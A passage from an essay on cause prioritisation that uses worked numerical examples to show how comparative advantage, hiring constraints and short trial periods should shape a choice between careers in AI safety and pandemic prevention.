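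Few donors should let this argument decide where they give. Nobody has found another civilisation or knows whether one would create anything people would value. The argument also concerns only the far future, since other civilisations can't replace the eight billion people who would die. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today therefore has no reason to change their ranking. For a longtermist, though, even a modest chance that the argument is right makes non-AI extinction risks somewhat less important.

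### Comparative advantage and personal fit

A donation has the same effect whoever gives it, but the value of a year of work depends on who does it. In the worked example, the newcomer should work on AI only if they would get more than 2.5 times as much done there as they would working on pandemics.

When several people have to fill different roles, it also matters what the others can do. Suppose an organisation has one post in AI safety and one in pandemic prevention, and two applicants, Ana and Ben. Ana would be better at both jobs:

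| | Work done each year in AI | Gain in survival | Work done each year in pandemics | Gain in survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 units | 0.033 points | 1 unit | 0.027 points |
| Ben | 2 units | 0.022 points | 0.1 units | 0.003 points |

If Ana considers only her own work, she should take the AI post. Ben would then take the pandemic post, where he would contribute little, and together they would add 0.036 points. If they swapped posts, they would add 0.049. Ana is 1.5 times as good as Ben at AI safety but ten times as good at pandemic prevention, so her comparative advantage is in pandemics.

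That advice depends on the posts and the other applicants, even if Ana's skills and the two risks stay the same. If the organisation could hire two AI researchers instead, both should work on AI, where they would add 0.055 points. If a third applicant, Cara, were as good as Ana at pandemic work, Ana should take the AI post and Cara the pandemic one, for a total of 0.060 points.

Now suppose Ana has taken the pandemic post, and Dan, who has the same abilities, asks the same adviser what to do. The adviser should recommend AI work, where Dan would do 3 units of work a year, compared with Ben's 2. Even if the number of posts weren't fixed, pandemic work would stop being the better choice once enough newcomers had followed the advice Ana got.

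People often don't know how good they would be at a job, so a short trial, like a study, can be valuable because it may change their choice. Suppose a newcomer expects to work for ten years and would do one unit of work a year on pandemics. In AI safety, she has a 30% chance of being exceptional and doing 5 units a year, and a 70% chance of doing only half a unit. On average, she would add 0.020 points a year in AI safety, compared with 0.027 in pandemics. Without a trial, she would do better to choose pandemics, where she would add 0.27 points over ten years. If three months of AI safety work would show her whether she is exceptional, she could stay if she is and switch to pandemics if she isn't. She can then expect to add about 0.35 points in the remaining time.
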